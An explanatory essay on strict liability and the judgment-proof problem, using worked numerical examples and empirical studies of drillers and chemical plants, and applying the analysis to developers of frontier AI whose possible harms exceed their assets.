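# Strict liability for AI harms larger than the developer can pay

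## What is strict liability, and why might it replace regulation?

Strict liability is a legal rule under which anyone who causes a harm must pay for it, however careful they were. The standard example of an activity it covers is blasting with explosives. The rule is part of tort law, which determines when the victim of an accident, such as a pedestrian hit by a car or a household whose well was polluted by a factory, can recover losses from whoever caused it. Some legal scholars now propose strict liability as the main way to govern advanced artificial intelligence (AI), with detailed safety regulation in a lesser role.

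Most accidents fall under a different rule, negligence, which makes injurers pay only if they took less care than the law required, however badly the victim is hurt. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) describes negligence as the dominant rule and strict liability as the exception for certain especially dangerous activities. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out much of the theory below.

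Damages are the money a court orders an injurer to pay. Compensatory damages equal the victim's loss, and punitive damages are an additional amount meant to punish or deter.

Under regulation, a legislature or an agency tells firms what they must do, inspects them, and can fine a firm or stop its work before anyone is harmed. Under liability, officials prescribe nothing in advance, and a court orders a firm to pay for harm after it happens. Lawyers call the first approach *ex ante* and the second *ex post*. Liability can still prevent accidents, because a firm that expects to pay for them has a reason to take precautions.

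### How a duty to pay produces care

Suppose a firm's activity has a 10 per cent chance of causing $100 million of harm to people outside the firm, and a precaution costing $4 million would halve that chance. The expected harm, or the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, is $10 million without the precaution and $5 million with it. The precaution reduces expected harm by more than it costs, so society as a whole gains if the firm takes it, but whether the firm gains depends on the liability rule.

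| The firm's choice | Expected harm to others | Firm's expected cost, no liability | Firm's expected cost, negligence | Firm's expected cost, strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No precaution | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Precaution | 5 | 4 | 4 | 9 |

(The negligence column assumes that the court counts the precaution as part of the care the law requires.)

With no liability, the firm saves 4 by doing nothing, and outsiders bear the risk. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a negative externality. Under strict liability, the firm expects to pay 10 without the precaution and 9 with it, so it takes the precaution, although no official has told it to and perhaps no official knows that the precaution exists. The firm now internalises the harm, meaning that it bears the expected cost of its activity to others and so takes that cost into account. If the precaution cost 6, the total with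 it would be 11, and the firm would rightly decline to spend 6 to avert an expected loss of 5.

Suppose a firm spends *x* on care, which makes an accident less likely or less severe. Let *p(x)* be the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and let *h* be the harm an accident causes. The best level of care for society minimizes *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A strictly liable firm pays *x* for its care and *h* whenever an accident occurs, so its own expected cost is also *x + p(x)h*, and it chooses the same *x* that a fully informed planner would.

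A negligence rule also leads the firm to take the precaution in the table, and at less expense to it. But the court then has to know what the precaution costs, how much it reduces the risk and whether the firm took it. Under strict liability, causation aside, the court needs to observe only the harm. This difference matters most for precautions that courts cannot easily see or judge. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell 2018) gives the example of a construction firm with an ageing crane. Evidence that the firm clearly needed a newer one would be hard to produce, so under negligence the firm may keep the old crane. Under strict liability it must pay for any crane accident, so it has a reason to work out whether a replacement is worth the money.

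### Why strict liability also limits the activity itself

Risk depends on how much care a firm takes and on its activity level, meaning whether and how much it engages in the risky activity. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that the two rules differ sharply in their effect on activity level.

Suppose the firm in the example earns 7 from each round of its activity, before paying for precautions or accidents. Under negligence, it spends 4 on the precaution, owes nothing if an accident happens anyway, and keeps 3, so it carries on. Yet each round imposes an expected harm of 5 on other people, so society loses 2. Under strict liability, the firm faces the full cost of 9, which exceeds 7, so it stops. More generally, a firm expands until the benefit of one more round falls to what that round costs it, which is *x* under negligence and *x + p(x)h* under strict liability.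 The difference is the expected harm that remains after due care, so it is largest for activities that stay dangerous even when done carefully.

In a competitive market, strict liability reduces harmful activity by raising its price. In Shavell's example, if careful taxi drivers owe nothing to the pedestrians they hit, fares do not reflect those injuries, so passengers take too many rides and more pedestrians get hurt. If drivers must pay, fares rise by the expected cost of the injuries and demand falls. When the victims are the firm's own customers and understand the risk, they count it as part of the price and buy less even without liability, which people outside the transaction cannot do.

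This result is limited because victims' behaviour can matter too. A pedestrian who expects full compensation has less reason to stay off dangerous roads. The usual remedy is to deny payment to careless victims, but that controls only how carefully people walk, not how much. Shavell proved that no liability rule based only on the parties' care and the harm done can get both sides' activity levels right. Strict liability is the better choice when it is more important to control the injurer's activity than the victim's. This seems true of accidents in which bystanders can do little to protect themselves, such as a plane crashing into a house.

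### Abnormally dangerous activities

Courts imposed strict liability for dangerous activities well before economists had a theory of it. The leading case is *Rylands v Fletcher*, which the House of Lords decided in 1868. Two mill owners in England had a reservoir built over disused mine shafts, and the water broke through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's neighbouring coal mine. The engineer and contractor who did the work had not taken reasonable care, but the owners themselves knew of no weakness in the site. The Lords held the owners liable anyway. They adopted the lower court's rule that a person who brings onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". Lord Cairns limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land, and Lord Cranworth added that such a person is responsible "however careful he may have been".

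American courts disagreed about the rule. According to Shavell's 2018 article, Massachusetts soon imposed strict liability on similar grounds, while New York, New Jersey, New Hampshire and Pennsylvania rejected *Rylands* in the 1870s and 1880s. A New York court refused to hold a company strictly liable for an exploding steam boiler because "We must have factories, machinery, dams, canals and railroads." But by the early 1900s most states had accepted some version of the rule, in cases about blasting, stored nitroglycerine and ice falling from a hotel's observation tower.

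The modern American test for strict liability comes from the Restatements of Torts. These are summaries of judge-made law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, and courts often follow them. The first, from 1938, applied strict liability to an activity if it carried a risk of serious harm that even the utmost care could not eliminate and if it was "not a matter of common usage". The second replaced these conditions with six factors, which *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Sykes 2007) lists. One is how the activity's value to the community compares with its dangers. The third returned to two conditions. An activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. As *Robust Rationales, Slender Doctrines* (2009) notes, the drafters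 no longer treated the activity's value as a direct factor.

The common usage condition is hard to justify if the purpose is to reduce accidents, because a dangerous activity does not become safer when many people engage in it. Shavell also found the condition in none of the 163 American decisions he examined from before the end of 1938, and he found no equivalent in any other country whose law he checked. He concludes that the advisers to the first Restatement invented it.

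Whether an activity is common could still decide a case about AI. Under the third Restatement, an activity can count as common because a large fraction of people engage in it, or because it is pervasive in the community even though only one company does it, as with piping natural gas. Only a few companies, the frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, but people use those models everywhere, so a court could plausibly call the activity common or uncommon. A statute could remove the doubt. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from AI, has drafted a model bill that declares the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous.

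### The case for applying the rule to AI

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, is the leading proponent of this approach. He starts from the fact that developers of frontier AI create risks for other people that they do not bear themselves, which is an externality. The textbook answer to an externality is often a tax, but *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) explains why he prefers liability for AI. A carbon tax works because each tonne of carbon dioxide adds a roughly known amount to climate risk, while nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. With AI, he argues, nobody can say in advance how much risk a given training run adds, but he expects that claimants will often be able to trace a harm to a particular system and its developer.

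Weil thinks negligence is too narrow for AI harms. He points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that if a driver runs someone over in a large SUV, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed such a large car. Similarly, a court hearing an AI case would tend to ask whether the developer ran the customary safety tests, but not whether anyone should have released such a poorly understood system. This is Shavell's point about activity levels applied to AI. It has extra force here because researchers do not yet know how to make highly capable AI systems reliably safe, so a developer could follow every established practice and still release something dangerous. Strict liability would give the developer a financial reason to look for better safeguards or delay the release.

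The main argument against relying on regulation is that developers understand the abilities and weaknesses of their own models better than any agency does. An agency that writes detailed rules will make some too strict and others too lax, and will have to keep revising them as the technology changes. Strict liability lets developers choose their own precautions and holds them liable for the harm that results. It also spares courts from having to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. Courts must still decide causation, and Weil accepts that some harms have causes too indirect for a lawsuit. If one company publishes a model, and this pushes a rival into a careless release that hurts someone, the victim has no realistic claim against the first company.

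Strict liability might suppress useful innovation. Weil replies that it discourages a project only when the expected harm begins to rival the benefits, which is when society should want the developer to hesitate. That argument is incomplete if much of the benefit goes to people who never pay the developer. Shavell illustrates this with a blasting firm that causes $5,000 of harm per job and brings $1,000 of benefit to third parties. The correct charge is $4,000 per job, but strict liability alone charges the firm $5,000 and negligence charges it nothing. Combining strict liability with a $1,000 subsidy produces the correct charge. Weil also favours subsidies for the public benefits of AI, but somebody would have to estimate those benefits, which is no easier than estimating the risks.

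Weil would keep regulation but make liability the main instrument, with others filling the gaps. He would also add compulsory insurance and a new use of punitive damages. Other scholars reject putting liability first. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls tort liability inadequate for the task and in some respects perverse, and argues for regulation before harm occurs.

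The argument assumes that claimants can collect the payment. The firm in the worked example chose the precaution because it expected to pay 100 after an accident. But a company is a legal person separate from its owners, and under limited liability its shareholders can lose what they invested but don't have to pay the company's debts. Claimants can ordinarily collect only from the company's reachable assets, meaning those they could get from it after the accident, and from any insurance. Lawyers call an injurer "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay the damages in full. For liability to work well as an incentive, Shavell writes, injurers must have "assets approximating the harm they might cause". That is a demanding condition for AI. Weil himself, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, places most of the expected harm in catastrophes too large for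 compensation to be feasible.

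## What happens to a firm's care when the harm exceeds its assets?

Liability deters less when the injurer cannot pay in full, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Summers's *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983) was one of the first formal treatments, and Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) built the model that most later writers start from. A person with $30,000 treats a judgment of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, since either takes everything. In Shavell's corporate example, an electric utility with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, only because it cannot lose more than the $100 million.

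### How limited assets change the firm's choice

Let *H* be the harm an accident would cause and *y* the firm's reachable assets. The socially best level of care still minimizes *x + p(x)H*, as it does when the firm can pay in full. But the firm cannot pay more than it has, so under strict liability it minimizes *x + p(x)min(H, y)*, where *min(H, y)* is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Assume for now that the firm is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average gain or loss, and that spending on care does not reduce what claimants can collect. Assume also that the firm carries no insurance (Shavell shows that a firm that cannot pay in full has less reason to buy any).

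If the firm's assets cover the harm, the two expressions are the same and the firm takes the right amount of care; otherwise it takes too little. It adds care until the last dollar spent on care saves it one dollar of expected loss. Society's best level of care satisfies *1 = −p′(x)H*, while the firm's choice satisfies *1 = −p′(x)y*, where *−p′(x)* is how much a little more care lowers the accident probability. Each extra unit of care lowers that probability by less than the one before, so a firm with less at stake stops sooner, and a firm with few enough assets spends nothing on care.

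The firm also engages in the activity too readily. It goes ahead whenever the benefit exceeds the cost of care plus the damages it expects to pay, which are less than the expected harm to others. Strict liability's main advantage over negligence was supposed to be that it controls how much firms engage in risky activities, and limited assets undermine that control.

Once the harm *H* exceeds the firm's assets *y*, the firm takes the same care whether the accident would cost slightly more than *y* or a thousand times more.

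A hypothetical example shows how large these effects can be. A firm has reachable assets of $200 billion (*y* = 200, in billions of dollars), and its activity could cause a $5 trillion accident (*H* = 5,000). The yearly chance of an accident is *p(x) = 0.02/(1 + x)*, where *x* is the firm's yearly spending on care in billions of dollars. The chance is 2 per cent if the firm spends nothing, and it falls more and more slowly as spending rises.

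The cost to society is *x + 100/(1 + x)*, which is lowest when the firm spends 9 on care. The chance of an accident is then 0.2 per cent, the expected harm is 10, and the total cost is 19. But the firm minimizes its own cost, *x + 4/(1 + x)*, so it spends only 1, and the chance of an accident is 1 per cent. The firm's cost is then 3 (1 for care and an expected payment of 2), but the cost to society is 51.

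This firm could easily spend 9 a year on care, and it could even afford to pay the expected harm of 10 every year. But it cannot pay 5,000 at once, so it leaves 96 per cent of the harm out of its calculation. It will also take up the activity for any benefit above 3. If the activity is worth 10 to the firm, it goes ahead and expects to gain 7, while society as a whole loses 41. Nobody should do the activity, because even with the best possible care it would cost society 19, which is more than the benefit of 10.

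Suppose the possible harm is ten times larger, at $50 trillion. The best level of care rises to about 31, but the firm still spends 1, and the expected cost to society rises from 51 to 501. The firm also ignores harm beyond its assets when it chooses which accidents to prevent. Suppose a $200 billion accident and a $5 trillion accident are equally likely, and the firm can halve the chance of one of them. Both measures save it the same amount, so it will pick the cheaper one.

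When the potential harm grows, a firm that might escape liability, for example because nobody can trace the harm, takes more care, but a firm that already cannot pay in full does not. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, separates these two problems, which earlier writers had treated as one. A very rich firm that expects courts to hold it liable for only 4 per cent of its accidents would face an average payment of 200 for each one, the same as a firm with assets of 200, and would also spend 1 on care. If the harm rose tenfold, the rich firm's average payment would rise to 2,000 and it would spend about 5.3, while the firm with limited assets would still spend 1. If both problems occur together, as they might with an AI accident whose cause is hard to prove, the firm has even less to lose. With assets of 200 and an even chance of escaping liability,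 it would spend only about 0.4.

### Why negligence holds up better

Under negligence, a firm that takes the care the law requires pays nothing after an accident, so a firm with limited assets has a stronger reason to take that care than under strict liability. Suppose the courts set the standard at the best level of care, 9, and the firm has assets of 1,250. Under strict liability, it would spend 4 on care and expect to pay another 5 in damages. Raising its care to 9 would cost 5 more but reduce its expected payment only to 2.5, so it would stay at 4. Under negligence, the same increase removes the entire expected payment of 5, which just makes it worthwhile.

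Under negligence, the firm therefore complies once its assets reach 1,250, a quarter of the harm, whereas strict liability produces the same care only when its assets reach 5,000. The fraction depends on the formula chosen for the accident probability, but Shavell proved that the threshold under negligence is always below the full harm. The table extends the example to firms of different sizes, in billions of dollars. The right outcome is for the firm to spend 9 on care and enter the activity only if the benefit exceeds 19.

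| Reachable assets | Care under strict liability | Care under negligence | Firm enters if benefit exceeds (strict liability) | Firm enters if benefit exceeds (negligence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 800 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 1,250 | 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 2,450 | 6 | 9 | 13 | 9 |
| 5,000 | 9 | 9 | 19 | 9 |

The choice of rule doesn't change how much care the firm with assets of 200 takes, because being negligent costs it 3 and being careful costs it 9. A negligence rule increases care only among firms in the middle range, which can pay for a substantial part of the harm but not all of it.

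A firm with assets of 2,450 takes better care under negligence than under strict liability, but negligence does less to limit when it enters the activity. The firm will enter for any benefit above 9 under negligence, compared with 13 under strict liability. If the activity is worth 11 to the firm, strict liability keeps it out, while negligence lets it in at a net loss to society of 8. Which rule is better for such firms depends on whether the larger danger is that they work carelessly or that they take on work that should not be done at all.

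Negligence also requires courts to set the standard of care correctly, and mistakes matter more when the firm's assets are limited. Shavell notes in his later survey that if the standard is too low, the firm takes only as much care as the standard requires. The firm may give up on meeting a standard that is too high. For example, if the standard were slightly above 9, a firm with assets of 1,250 would lower its care to 4.

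Even a correct standard can lead a firm to take less care. If the harm rises from 5,000 to 6,000, the best level of care rises to almost 10. If a court raises the standard to match, the same firm will cut its care from 9 to 4, even though the activity has become more dangerous.

Courts might therefore do better by setting a lower standard of care for firms with fewer assets, and Ganuza and Gomez (2003) prove in *Optimal Negligence Rule Under Limited Liability* that they would. The best standard for such a firm is the highest one it would still rather meet than ignore. For the firm with assets of 200, that is 3. Lowering the standard from 9 to 3 would raise the firm's actual care from 1 to 3, halve the chance of an accident, and cut the cost to society from 51 to 28. However, the firm would still enter for any benefit above 3, and courts would have to know its finances as well as its technology.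 They would also have to excuse the firm from precautions because it could not pay for the damage, which would be hard to defend to the victims.

Another objection is that a negligent firm can often escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened even if it had taken due care. When Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan add this defence to the model, negligence loses its advantage over strict liability. A firm with assets of 1,250 that spends 4 on care has a 0.4 per cent chance of an accident, compared with 0.2 per cent at due care, so half of its accidents would have happened anyway. It therefore expects to pay 2.5 in damages instead of 5, and its total cost falls to 6.5, which is less than the 9 it would spend to comply. It takes exactly as much care as it would under strict liability, but its lower costs make it more willing to enter the activity. The usual claim that negligence is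 the better rule for firms that cannot pay therefore rests partly on a model that leaves out this defence.

### When the money for care comes out of the same assets

In the model so far, care doesn't use up the firm's assets, just as paying attention while driving doesn't use up the driver's savings. But companies mostly pay for care with money. The economist T. Randolph Beard showed in 1990 that this can reverse the basic result, so that a firm unable to pay for the harm takes too much care.

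*A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002) gives a simple version of his argument. If a firm with assets *y* spends *x* on care, claimants can take only *y − x* after an accident. The firm therefore minimizes *x + p(x)(y − x)*, where *p(x)* is the chance of an accident. Because the firm would lose its remaining assets in an accident anyway, each dollar spent on care effectively costs it only *1 − p(x)*, as if care were subsidized at rate *p(x)*. A large enough subsidy can outweigh the firm's weaker incentive to take care when it can't lose more than its assets.

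For rare catastrophes the subsidy is tiny. In the running example it is about 1 per cent, and it raises the firm's spending on care from 1 to 1.005. The firm would take more care than is best only if it had assets between about 4,999 and 5,009, enough to pay for practically all of the harm. Beard's reversal matters for likely accidents. For example, a firm with a one in five chance of bankrupting itself this year in effect receives a 20 per cent subsidy on its care.

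The argument also assumes that the firm keeps money in the business that its owners would do better to take out. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) points out that a firm facing possible bankruptcy should pay its spare earnings to shareholders before an accident can take them. Each dollar spent on care then costs the shareholders a full dollar of dividends, so the subsidy disappears and the firm takes too little care. The paper also shows that the subsidy shrinks towards zero if the firm can revise its spending continuously instead of fixing it for a period.

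This reply is strong for a mature company that has no better use for its profits, but weaker for a fast-growing one, which may keep its earnings to invest them profitably. The effect is so small for unlikely accidents that whether the reply holds hardly changes the running example. The subsidy also does not arise when a statute, rather than the firm's wealth, limits the payment, because spending on care does not lower a legal cap.

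When care is paid for in money, the ranking of the two liability rules can also reverse. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that strict liability then produces more care than negligence, both for companies and for risk-averse individuals. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan again attribute this to the causation defence. The subsidy is worth more to a firm the more often it expects to pay damages, and a firm that can use the defence expects to pay less often. The firm with assets of 200 spends about 1.005 under strict liability and 1.003 under negligence. That difference is $2 million a year, while spending under either rule is about $8 billion below the best level of care. MacMinn's result is a good reason to doubt that negligence always does better, but strict liability still produces far too little care in cases of this kind.

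### Care that limits the damage

Some precautions, such as lifeboats on a ship, make an accident less harmful without making it less likely. For an AI developer, the ability to shut down a system that has already begun to cause damage would be one such precaution. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003) show in *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies* that limited assets have a harsher effect on this type of care, because the firm takes either the right amount of it or none.

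Suppose the chance of a $5 trillion accident is 1 per cent whatever the firm does, but a containment system costing $5 billion a year would reduce the harm to $1 trillion. The system is worth having because it reduces expected harm to society by $40 billion. The firm with assets of $200 billion will not buy it, because the accident would bankrupt the firm in either case and it gains nothing from making the harm less severe.

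A firm with assets of 1,200 will not buy the containment system either, although it could pay for the contained accident in full. Containment costs it 15 a year, made up of 5 for the system and 10 in expected damages, while without containment it expects to lose only 12. In effect, the firm chooses to risk insolvency because that is cheaper than remaining able to pay. It installs the system only if its assets are at least 1,500. Negligence again does better, leaving aside the causation defence. If courts treat the system as part of due care, the firm installs it once its assets reach 500.

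Firms can usually reduce both the probability and the size of an accident, and a firm that can't pay for the full harm may spend too much on one and too little on the other. If the accident probability follows the original formula and the containment system is available, the best plan is to spend 5 on containment and about 3.5 on prevention. A firm with assets of 1,200 instead spends nothing on containment and about 3.9 on prevention. It overspends on prevention because, without containment, an accident would cost it 1,200 instead of 1,000. An outsider who saw only its prevention budget might think it unusually careful, but the expected cost to society is about 24, compared with 13 under the best plan.

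If the same measure reduces both the probability of an accident and the harm it causes, as driving more slowly does, the firm takes either the right amount of care or too little. This group of cases mostly strengthens the basic result. It also gives reason to doubt that a firm facing ruin will at least try to keep the accident small.

### Fear of ruin and future profits

A risk-averse firm will give up some average profit to avoid a large loss. If its owners or managers fear bankruptcy, the firm may take more care than calculated above. Shavell notes that a risk-averse injurer whose assets just equal the harm would presumably take more care than is best for society. By the same reasoning, a risk-averse firm whose assets fall slightly short of the harm could also take too much care, which reverses the basic result.

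Far below that range, the firm's aversion to ruin would have to be extreme. The firm with assets of 200 chooses care of 9 only if it treats losing them as seriously as a risk-neutral firm would treat losing 5,000, or 25 times as much. Diversified investors have little reason to be that averse to the ruin of any one company. Founders and managers have more reason, since an accident could end their careers. But fear of bankruptcy still doesn't make the firm take more care as the potential harm grows beyond its assets, because a $50 trillion accident would ruin it no more completely than a $5 trillion one.

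If an accident puts a profitable firm out of business, its owners lose its future profits as well as the assets on its balance sheet. Van ’t Veld and his co-authors therefore use the firm's market value to measure what owners could lose. In their model, shareholders pay damages only if the damages are less than the value of the shares they would give up in bankruptcy. A company with $50 billion of assets and $150 billion of expected future profits would behave like the firm with 200 in the running example. If the future profits were worth 1,200 instead, the owners could lose 1,250, and the firm would spend 4 on care.

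This considerably weakens the judgment-proof problem for valuable companies, but a firm worth less than the harm it could cause still takes less than the best level of care. The incentive is also unreliable, because a firm close to failure for other reasons has few future profits to lose.

Monopoly profits make a firm in a dangerous industry worth more and so more careful, but Van ’t Veld and colleagues show that they never fully solve the problem of too little care. A firm that could cause more harm than its capital is worth would have to charge more than the price that is best for society before its value covered the harm. At that best price, the firm is worth too little and takes too little care.

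Competition can make the problem worse. When large and small firms have the same costs per unit of output, a small firm that expects to escape most of its liability can undercut a larger one that expects to pay in full. In this model, only the smallest firms survive once the law imposes liability, and they take too little care. The paper stresses that economies of scale can change this outcome, and training frontier AI models is expensive enough that very small firms are unlikely to take over the industry. But the small firms' advantage comes from having little to lose, so a large company may be able to get some of it by placing its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets.

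## Do firms that cannot pay really take less care?

The model predicts that a firm takes less care when claimants could not collect full compensation from it. This is hard to test because outsiders rarely see what a firm spends on care. Researchers instead count outcomes that care should prevent, such as spills, leaks and abandoned wells.

Comparing rich firms with poor ones doesn't establish whether being unable to pay makes a firm less careful. If small drilling companies spill more per well than large ones, they may be careless because they are poor. But they may also be poor because their work is dangerous, if their owners deliberately made them judgment-proof by keeping money out of them so that nobody could collect after an accident. Small companies may also have older equipment.

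Even in theory, care does not always rise with wealth. Miceli and Segerson show that when lawsuits are expensive, a firm can spend so much on care that what remains is not worth suing for. Once its assets grow past a certain point, this strategy costs too much and the firm's care suddenly drops.

The most informative studies therefore look at changes in the law that altered how much existing firms stood to lose.

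### Texas requires bonds from its drillers

Operators must plug an oil or gas well once it stops producing, but a bankrupt operator may leave the job to the state. A 2001 Texas law required every operator to post a bond, which in effect privately insures damage that the operator's own assets would not cover. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers based each operator's premium on its finances and safety record. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used this law to measure what happens when firms can no longer escape liability through bankruptcy.

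The rule took effect in March 2002, but each firm had to comply only when it next renewed its annual licence, so for a year some firms operated with bonds while similar firms operated without them. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months, so firms could not choose their own deadlines. Four-fifths of the firms had annual revenue below about $1.05 million, while the largest took in about $2.3 billion.

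In the year the rule took effect, the share of firms leaving the industry rose by 5 to 7 percentage points, from about 10 per cent. The table gives Boomhower's estimates by firm size, counting operators with the same owner as one firm. An orphan well is one that a departing operator leaves unplugged, and a lease is the tract on which an operator may drill.

| Size of firm | Yearly exit rate without the rule | Exit rate as the rule came in | Orphan wells per lease left by departing firms, before | Orphan wells per lease, after |
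|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 20.8% | 30.6% | 0.142 | 0.054 |
| Second fifth | 15.8% | 26.7% | 0.086 | 0.027 |
| Middle fifth | 9.0% | 14.4% | 0.061 | 0.011 |
| Fourth fifth | 5.3% | 8.9% | 0.051 | 0.046 |
| Largest fifth | 4.3% | 5.7% | 0.021 | 0.005 |

The changes are statistically clear for the three smaller groups but not for the two larger ones. The model predicts this pattern, since a firm that could already pay for its damage has no reason to change when the law requires it to insure. Across the state, departing firms left about 16 orphan wells a month before the requirement and about 3 a month after it.

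Violations of the state's water protection rules fell by about 23 per cent, and the decline came from small drillers. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes from a well out of control, fell by 69 per cent relative to the number of active drilling rigs. Other changes in the industry could have caused part of these declines, so Boomhower also compared Texas with Louisiana, which had no such rule change. With this comparison, the estimated fall in blowouts was smaller, at 51 per cent, while the estimates for exit and orphan wells hardly changed.

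The rule also reduced small firms' risky activity. The smallest four-fifths of firms cut their output by about 5 per cent when they became bonded. Many sold wells, and the smallest three-fifths transferred 15.6 per cent of their leases to other operators in the year of the rule, compared with 9 per cent in a normal year. Most of the production went to larger firms with better environmental records, and some high-cost production stopped altogether. Boomhower suggests that the social cost of this production may have exceeded its benefit. Some firms had apparently been able to stay in business only because their limited assets left other people bearing the risk, although a small firm might also have left because it could not raise the cash for a premium.

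The study is good evidence that liability works better when firms are required to be able to pay. It is weaker evidence about how carefully any given firm behaves, because the drillers with the worst records left the market, which would have improved the average even if the remaining firms had changed nothing. Insurers also checked safety records, so they supervised drillers as well as providing money. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual operators, so the largest improvement in the study is a statewide figure.

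### A court ruling protects parent companies

The second change in the law instead made it harder to collect. Under the Superfund law of 1980, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can make the owners and operators of a toxic site pay to clean it up. If a subsidiary runs the site and goes bankrupt, the agency may try to collect from the parent company. Until 1998, federal courts disagreed about when it could. In some regions a parent was liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. In others it was liable only if it had abused the legal separation between the two companies, for example by using the subsidiary for fraud.

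In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the broader tests. A parent company that respects its legal separation from a subsidiary now pays only if it ran the polluting facility itself. In the model's terms, the ruling reduced the reachable assets from the whole corporate group's to the subsidiary's, but only in regions where the broader tests had applied. About half the plants in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) were in those regions, and the other half served as the comparison group.

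The data cover 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, averaging 2.8 plants each. The main comparison is between plants with the same parent, and allows for trends in each chemical. In the five years after the ruling, the newly protected plants increased their toxic releases to the ground by 5 to 9 per cent relative to the others.

Akey and Appel then checked the cases where the model predicts no change. A parent's liability matters only if the subsidiary cannot pay, so the ruling should not affect financially sound subsidiaries. As predicted, the increase came from subsidiaries with below-average credit scores. Sounder subsidiaries and plants without a parent company showed no increase. A regional slump or a change in local attitudes to pollution is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

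Production and employment at the plants did not measurably change, but the plants became about 15 to 17 per cent less likely to report investing in cleaner production processes, such as modified equipment. The firms were making about the same amount of product with less care. Emissions of chemicals known to harm people rose about as much as emissions of other chemicals.

I would trust the direction of the effect more than the exact percentage. Nearly 85 per cent of the observations show no ground releases, and the study uses logarithms, which do not exist for zero, so the authors added one pound to every figure. A percentage calculated this way can depend on the amount added, but they report that adding 1,000 pounds instead made no material difference. They also found a similar increase among plants that were already releasing chemicals to the ground before the ruling. Another reason for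 caution is that the plants report their own releases, although the EPA audits them and can fine them for false reports.

The ruling may also have changed the EPA's behaviour. The agency had less reason to pursue a subsidiary close to insolvency once it could no longer collect from the parent, so some plants may have polluted more because they expected fewer claims. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Too Liable To Regulate* (2026) describes a similar problem with gas wells and coal mines, where regulators decline to enforce clean-up laws against financially weak firms, apparently because enforcement could bankrupt the firm and leave taxpayers with the wells and mines. If so, a firm that cannot pay also has less to fear from regulators.

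### Firms that arrange to be unable to pay

In 1973, Allied Chemical handed over production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. Allied supplied the raw materials and bought back the finished pesticide. Kepone dust soon covered the plant's floor, and its fumes irritated the skin and eyes of workers at a nearby ice distribution plant. The authorities fined Life Sciences $3.8 million but never collected, because by then the company was worth $32. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) describes this case and then examines how common such arrangements are.

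Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied industries that expose workers to dangerous substances. Years can pass between exposure and disease, and the eventual damages are very large. A large company therefore has both a reason and the time to move the hazardous task into a separate small firm, which can close before anyone falls ill. Ringleb and Wiggins found that when American liability rules became stricter in the early 1970s, small corporations entered the risky sectors at a substantially different rate, and many of them entered the industries with the highest potential liability.

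That evidence is about the structure of industries. It doesn't show that any particular company split itself up to avoid paying, and small firms enter industries for many other reasons. A count of firms also doesn't measure how much care they take.

Alberini and Austin looked at harm itself, comparing the number of people injured in chemical spills at fixed sites across American states and years. States have their own versions of the Superfund law, some of which impose strict liability while others require proof of negligence. The number of states with strict liability rose from 27 to 40 between 1987 and 1995.

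The paper's estimate of how strict liability affects injuries is not very secure, because it changes sign with the statistical method. States with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as otherwise comparable states, and still about 40 per cent more after the authors allowed for permanent differences between states. But states with many past spills and injuries were also more likely to adopt strict liability. When the authors modelled that choice, strict liability was associated with about half as many injuries. The paper may also overstate its precision, because the authors could not compute the usual correction to their margins of error.

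Their results by plant size bear more directly on the judgment-proof problem. In states with strict liability, a 1 per cent increase in the number of small manufacturing plants was associated with 1.24 per cent more injuries, while the number of larger plants made no difference. In states with negligence rules, injuries rose instead with the number of larger plants, by 1.73 per cent for each 1 per cent increase. One explanation is that strict liability led large firms to pass their riskiest work to small ones.

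Another explanation is that large firms became more careful under strict liability and small ones did not, which would not require any work to have moved between them. State totals cannot separate these two explanations because the records usually did not identify who caused a spill. The study also counts a plant as small if it has fewer than 20 employees, even though a very rich company may own it. A later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* concludes more cautiously that small firms may have specialized in riskier processes but that their number has not necessarily grown.

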